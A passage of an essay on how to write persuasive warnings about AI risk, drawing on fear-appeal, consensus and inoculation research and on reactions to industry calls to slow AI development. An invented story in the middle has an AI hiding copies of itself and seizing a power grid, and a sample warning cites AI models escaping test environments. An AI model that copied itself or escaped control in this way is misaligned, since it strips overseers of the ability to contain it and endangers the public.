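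Two experiments by Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris offer a rough comparison. In the first, published in 2006, students who watched *The Daily Show* make fun of both 2004 presidential candidates came to think less of them. In the second, published in 2008, students who watched Stephen Colbert pretend to support Republicans became more favourable to President George W. Bush and to Republicans in Congress.

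We would expect these results if Stewart's signals worked and Colbert's deadpan misled people. But the clips came from different years and contained different jokes, so the signals may not explain the results.

Stating a moral may make a story less persuasive. People absorbed in a story tend to argue with it less, and a lecture can break their absorption or make them resist being told what to think. The first thirteen episodes of *Hum Log* had poor ratings, and viewers complained about "didactic sermons" on family planning. The producers toned these down and added a plot about criminals and corrupt politicians, and the programme became a hit. Because they made both changes, the sermons may not have been the main problem. According to Singhal and Rogers, the new plot was popular but distracted from the programme's purpose.

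The same audience loved Ashok Kumar's epilogues, which were a kind of sermon. Kumar was a respected elder, and he spoke after the story ended, so he didn't interrupt it. A moral may be easier to accept from someone outside the story than from a character who suddenly starts lecturing.

The evidence on absorption is mixed. Among people who watched *Little Mosque*, those who were more absorbed showed less preference for white people afterwards. But the *Little Mosque* viewers as a group were slightly less absorbed than the people who watched *Friends*, whose attitudes hardly changed. A slightly less absorbing story can apparently still change attitudes.

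The later Indian serial *Jasoos Vijay* ("Detective Vijay"), broadcast in 2002 and 2003 to raise awareness of HIV, offers a possible compromise. Each episode ended with an epilogue in which the actor Om Puri summed up the plot, pointed out its dilemma and asked viewers to write in with their answer to a question. About a thousand letters and emails arrived each week. A question directs viewers' attention to the choice that matters without telling them what to conclude, and producers can learn from the replies how viewers understood the story. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking a question prevents more misreading than stating a moral or having no epilogue.

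Some producers look for misreadings before they broadcast. The makers of *Soul City*, a South African series, spend eighteen months preparing each season and its accompanying material, and test their messages on the intended audience. In one season, neighbours gather outside a house and make a noise to stop a man from beating his wife. The scene shows viewers something specific they can do, whereas a drama that only condemned the husband would have left them to work out how to respond.

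### An AI story, revised

The following example is an invented story that applies the evidence above. It is not a finding, because no published experiment seems to have tested these designs on fiction about AI.

In the first version, a company called Halden builds an AI, Orrin, that can design a new drug in an afternoon. Orrin escapes the company's computers, takes control of a city's power grid and outwits everyone who tries to stop it. The story ends with the city dark. The author meant to warn companies against releasing AI systems before they finish testing them. But nobody in the story makes a decision that the reader could object to, so a reader could easily decide that Orrin is magnificent, that machines are wicked, or that the government should build an Orrin before another country does.

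The revision begins on a Tuesday, when Orrin's tester, Tomas, tells Ruth Kessel, the head of Halden, that Orrin has twice hidden copies of itself during trials. He asks for three more weeks. Kessel is tired, decent and afraid that a rival will launch on Friday and take her largest customer. Her deputy, Imran, sides with her at first and argues with Tomas for most of a scene, but he rereads the test results that night and changes his mind. Kessel signs the release on Thursday anyway. Engineers at the rival company find the same fault and postpone their launch. They fix the fault, but the company loses the customer.

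When the power fails, the story goes straight to a hospital that had bought Orrin because Kessel said it was safe, where Imran is helping nurses carry patients downstairs. Orrin's cleverest move and the harm it does are now in the same scene, so a reader can't enjoy the move without seeing the harm.

Each change addresses a failure described above. The reader knows who made the harmful choice, when she made it and what she could have done instead. Kessel is sympathetic enough for a real executive to recognise herself in the character, but the story doesn't reward her. She doesn't spend the final pages heroically repairing the grid, because readers might then admire her sacrifice, as viewers admired Bhagwanti's. Imran needs evidence and a night's thought before he changes his mind, so he should not seem as weak as Mike. Halden resembles an ordinary company in the reader's country, which makes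 it harder for the reader to decide that such things happen only to other people.

Because the careful rival succeeds in the revision, a reader may still conclude that careful people should build AI, as several founders of real AI companies did. That conclusion suits this author, who objects only to a hasty release. An author who thinks nobody should build such a machine would need a different alternative, perhaps one where both companies agree to stop and an inspector checks that they have.

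To test the revision, a researcher could randomly assign readers to one version or the other and ask them to explain in their own words what caused the blackout and who could have prevented it. If the revision works, more readers of the second version should mention the decision to release Orrin on Thursday, and fewer should say only that the machine was evil. The researcher should also ask readers whether they would like to own an Orrin. A third group could read the revised story followed by a single question, such as "What would you have done in Imran's place?", to see whether an epilogue makes the meaning clearer to readers or just annoys them.

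## Which ways of giving a direct warning have worked?

Someone who warns about AI in a statement, report or speech can say directly what is wrong and what to do about it. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but mostly on topics such as smoking, vaccination and climate change.

| Design | Evidence from other subjects | Evidence from warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening people and telling them what would help | Hundreds of samples, mostly about health | One partial test |
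| Stating the conclusion outright | Several experiments | Apparently none |
| Reporting what most experts think | Dozens of experiments | None, only tests of messages in favour of AI |
| Inoculating people against a counter-argument | Dozens of experiments | None, only tests against persuasion by chatbots |
| Speaking against one's own interest | Several experiments | Apparently none |
| Making a sacrifice to show sincerity | A few studies | Apparently none |
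| Asking sceptics what a draft means | Interviews that uncovered misreadings | Apparently none |

### Fear and efficacy

A *fear appeal* is a message meant to frighten people into protecting themselves, such as the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why some fear appeals fail. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

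*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, describes the two possible results. People who think they can avert the danger try to do so, for example by getting vaccinated. Witte called this danger control. Frightened people who see no way out try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down or rejecting the message. The model therefore predicts that a report warning of human extinction without proposing a way to prevent it will push the readers it frightens into denial.

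*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, which puts the average recipient ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The average effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those without one.

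These results support only part of the theory. Messages with efficacy statements had larger effects, but messages without them still worked to some extent. Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the stronger claim that fear appeals backfire without efficacy statements, and found no other condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. Most of their comparisons were between different studies, which may have differed in more than their efficacy statements.

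Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied a stricter test, accepting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. Only six qualified. In these studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (0.71). This is the best evidence for the interaction Witte predicted, but six studies are not many. They suggest that fear without efficacy is ineffective rather than harmful.

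Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people that fear appeals worked better if they said the recommended action was effective, as when a message about tetanus called the vaccine the best protection. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. Only one study had varied the two messages separately, so it is too early to drop the message about capability. But a campaigner with room for one sentence should probably use it to explain why a law would reduce the danger, rather than how easy it is to email a politician.

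How well this applies to AI is uncertain. About 80 per cent of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated against tetanus. No one can slow down AI on their own. Climate change and pollution are more like AI in this respect, and fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer.

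In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. There is little sign that the effects fade, since they were no smaller in the 27 samples that researchers questioned more than two weeks later. But behaviour is harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

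One experiment assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed message about existential risk from AI. The fearful message raised their estimates of the risk most. The hopeful message produced the most support for regulation, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work and found the message more credible, but the three messages did not differ significantly in their effect on support. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

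### Stating the conclusion

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is 22 words long and does not say who should do what. This probably helped it attract signatures, since the heads of rival AI companies could sign it without agreeing on a policy. But it also leaves readers to supply the policy themselves, so one may conclude that companies should stop and another that the safest company should win.

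In 1952 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell tested whether a speaker should state the conclusion or leave it to the audience. Students heard one of two versions of a talk about devaluing the currency, which gave the same arguments but differed in whether the speaker stated the conclusion. On balance, more than twice as many students moved towards his position when he did. Some had heard that he was an economist, and others that he ran an importing business and so had something to gain. Students thought the businessman less fair than the economist, but he changed opinions about as much.

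In a 1997 meta-analysis of later experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found a smaller advantage for stating the conclusion, which is an easy change to make.

In July 2026, 1,386 AI company employees stated their conclusion outright in *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement names an actor and an action, but a reader could still miss that the action is to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

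### What most experts think

Many people underestimate how widely climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, so campaigners tell them. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested this message on 10,527 people. It substantially reduced misperceptions, by 0.47 standard deviations, but only slightly increased belief in climate change and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis did not make the message more effective. The consensus message worked better among right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, which is evidence against the worry that such messages persuade only people who already agree.

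*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, found a similar gap. A single message changed what people thought scientists believed by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs by only 0.12. One of its researchers, Aart van Stekelenburg, tried explaining what a scientific consensus is before reporting one. This helped with modified food but was less effective for climate change, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change*.

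Some researchers are more sceptical. Landrum and Slater describe disputes over the statistics behind consensus messages and failures to replicate the messages' effects. Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, lists a 2019 experiment in which the message provoked reactance among conservatives who dismissed climate change, and another from the same year that found no such reaction.

For AI, the larger obstacle is that experts disagree about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They disagreed about much else, and broadly saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. A writer could truthfully report that most of these experts thought the risk deserved attention, but not that most expected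 a catastrophe. Opponents could also easily refute an exaggerated claim of consensus.

The closest test on AI used messages meant to build support rather than warn of risk. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI.

### Inoculation

A true message may lose its effect when people also see a claim that contradicts it. In a 2017 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Other participants saw both this message and a real petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists, which denied that humans are causing global warming. These participants did not raise their estimates of the agreement.

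The researchers then tried *inoculation*, which means warning people about a misleading argument in advance and showing them how it fails. Before seeing the petition, some participants read that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. Their estimates still rose by about 6 points. Others read this warning and an explanation of what was wrong with the petition, for instance that some signatures were fake and fewer than 1 per cent of signatories had a background in climate science. Their estimates rose by about 13 points, or about two-thirds of the original gain.

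The idea dates from the early 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who had read weak objections to such a belief, along with rebuttals, resisted a later attack on it better than people who had read only arguments for it.

Inoculation can wear off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied a game that teaches players to recognise misinformation. Its effects lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but faded within about two months when they did not. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of such games and concluded that players had become more suspicious of all news, true or false, and no better at telling the two apart.

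*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before a language model tried to change their opinion. In one study, another group also learned about the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. However, these people were learning to resist an AI, not arguments that AI is harmless.

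A writer could inoculate readers against the charge that AI warnings are marketing by telling them to expect it, admitting that some companies do profit from seeming powerful, and pointing out that many academics with nothing to sell share the concern. The method works equally well for people who are wrong. A company could use it to prepare customers to ignore justified criticism, so writers should use it only against objections they can answer fairly.

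### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed students an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor. In some versions the speaker argued that prosecutors should have more power, and in others that they should have less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

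Adam Berinsky found a similar effect in politics when he tested corrections of a rumour that President Obama's health-care reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. The most effective correction quoted a Republican, who would have gained politically by leaving the rumour uncorrected.

The audience has to see that the speaker stands to lose. This was obvious in the criminal's case but is much less obvious when AI companies and their staff ask for a slowdown. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that quickly followed *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics called it virtue signalling, said it was naive about China, and suspected the signatories of wanting rules that would favour their employers. They also asked why the industry wanted the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

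Anthropic had faced the same suspicion a month earlier, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

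### Anthropic's six-week delay

A speaker can answer such doubts by giving something up. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a programme in Connecticut in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to buy solar panels. Volunteers who had themselves bought panels through the programme recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. The volunteers who bought panels may have been keener and better at persuading to begin with, but the researchers found a similar effect in follow-up experiments. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) found in other experiments that people considered climate researchers less credible if the researchers used a lot of energy at home.

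On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones.

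Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

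The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

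People who worry about AI had mixed reactions to the announcement. Lifland called it a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and now thought slowing to 85 was closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observed that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

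These critics were mainly asking whether the delay would make anyone safer. Whether the delay shows that Anthropic is sincere is a separate question, which depends on how much it hurt the company. Anthropic gave up time in a close race and moved skilled people away from building models. But according to Nolan, its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and Amodei could not have counted on it. Still, a sceptic could argue that a company interested only in publicity would have been glad to do the same.

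An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of a delay matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company would delay training with probability 0.6 and a publicity-seeking one with probability 0.3. After a delay, the reader should put the chance of sincerity at 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.27), or 18 per cent. If the delay were so expensive that a publicity-seeker would choose it with probability only 0.05, the answer would be 57 per cent. In the earlier example of a product warning, a reader had to put the chance of sincerity above about 38 per cent before the warning made them more worried. Under the same assumptions, this reader would still take a warning as reassurance unless the delay was the expensive kind.

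Nobody seems to have asked the public about the delay. Most people who commented on it in detail already believed in the danger, so their reactions do not show whether the delay persuaded anyone who thought AI warnings were marketing.

### Testing a draft on sceptics

Writers can check whether people understand a warning before they publish it. They should show the draft to people who are likely to resist it, such as someone who thinks AI is hype, someone who works for an AI company and someone who worries mainly about China. Each should read it alone, without any explanation, and then answer three questions in their own words:

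- What is the author afraid of?
- What does the author want done, and by whom?
- Who gains if people believe this?

The first answer shows whether the reader has pictured the right danger. The second is most likely to reveal a boomerang interpretation, such as the belief that the author wants America to build AI faster. The third reveals any suspicion of the author's motives.

The writer has to judge these answers by how accurately readers understood the text, not by whether they agreed with it. Writers tend to be generous to their own prose, so someone else should compare the answers with a statement of intent the writer wrote beforehand.

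Ten readers are usually enough to find a common misreading. If one reader in five would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of ten makes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. With five readers, the chance is about 67 per cent. Ten readers are too few to estimate how common the mistake is. A revised draft needs new readers, because the first ones have already had a chance to think about the text.

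Open questions uncovered the misreadings of Mr Biggott, but nobody seems to have evaluated this test on AI warnings.

### A vague warning, rewritten

The following warning is invented, but typical of many:

> AI is an existential threat to humanity, and even the people building it admit that it could kill us all. We must act now, before it is too late.

A reader could conclude from this that robots will attack people, that disaster is certain, that AI companies have an impressive product, or that "we" must build AI before an enemy does. Suppose the author is actually afraid that companies will lose control of AI as they use it to develop more capable systems, and wants inspectors to be able to stop them. A clearer version might read:

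> This summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that AI models had broken out of their test environments and gained access to real computer systems. That does not prove that AI will kill anyone, but companies now use AI to help build its successors, and they do not know how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers will obey them. Researchers disagree about how this will end. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A system that nobody can control would be as dangerous in America as in China, so building it first would not protect us. Congress should require independent inspectors to test each new model before a company uses it to develop the next one, and should let them stop the work if the model fails. The United States should press China to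 accept the same rule. Inspectors can stand up to a powerful company, as American regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 Max for twenty months until Boeing fixed it. You can ask your representative to support inspections. I do not work for an AI company or own shares in one.

| Change | Reading it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Real incidents, and a plain description of losing control | The author is afraid of conscious robots |
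| Researchers' estimates, and the fact that they disagree | Disaster is certain, or all experts expect it |
| An admission that companies cannot ensure obedience | The warning is praise for a powerful product |
| The comparison between America and China | America must build AI first |
| Congress as the responsible actor, with inspections as the action | "Act now" means whatever the reader already wanted |
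| The Boeing example | Nothing can be done |
| The author's lack of a financial interest | The author is selling AI |

The last two changes are mainly for readers who understand the warning but might give up or distrust the author. The final sentence should appear only if it is true, and an author who owns shares should say so.

The revision starts with events that have already happened, partly because of research by the consultancy Engagious. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people recorded their reactions as they heard different messages. The most persuasive case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and then turned to future catastrophes. It appealed to conservative and liberal men and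 women. The revision skips the first step because its subject is loss of control, and adding job losses could confuse readers about the main point. A campaign with more space could include both.

Some readers will understand the new version and still object. One might answer that regulators had approved the 737 Max before two of the planes crashed, so the example shows inspectors failing as well as succeeding. That criticism is fair, and the author might look for a better example. Another reader might think that China would never accept inspections.

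The new version is also about six times as long, so newspapers and social media users will quote only part of it. The author should decide in advance which sentence they most want people to repeat. The one that asks Congress for inspections is a better choice than the one about extinction, because someone who reads only that sentence will still know what the author wants.
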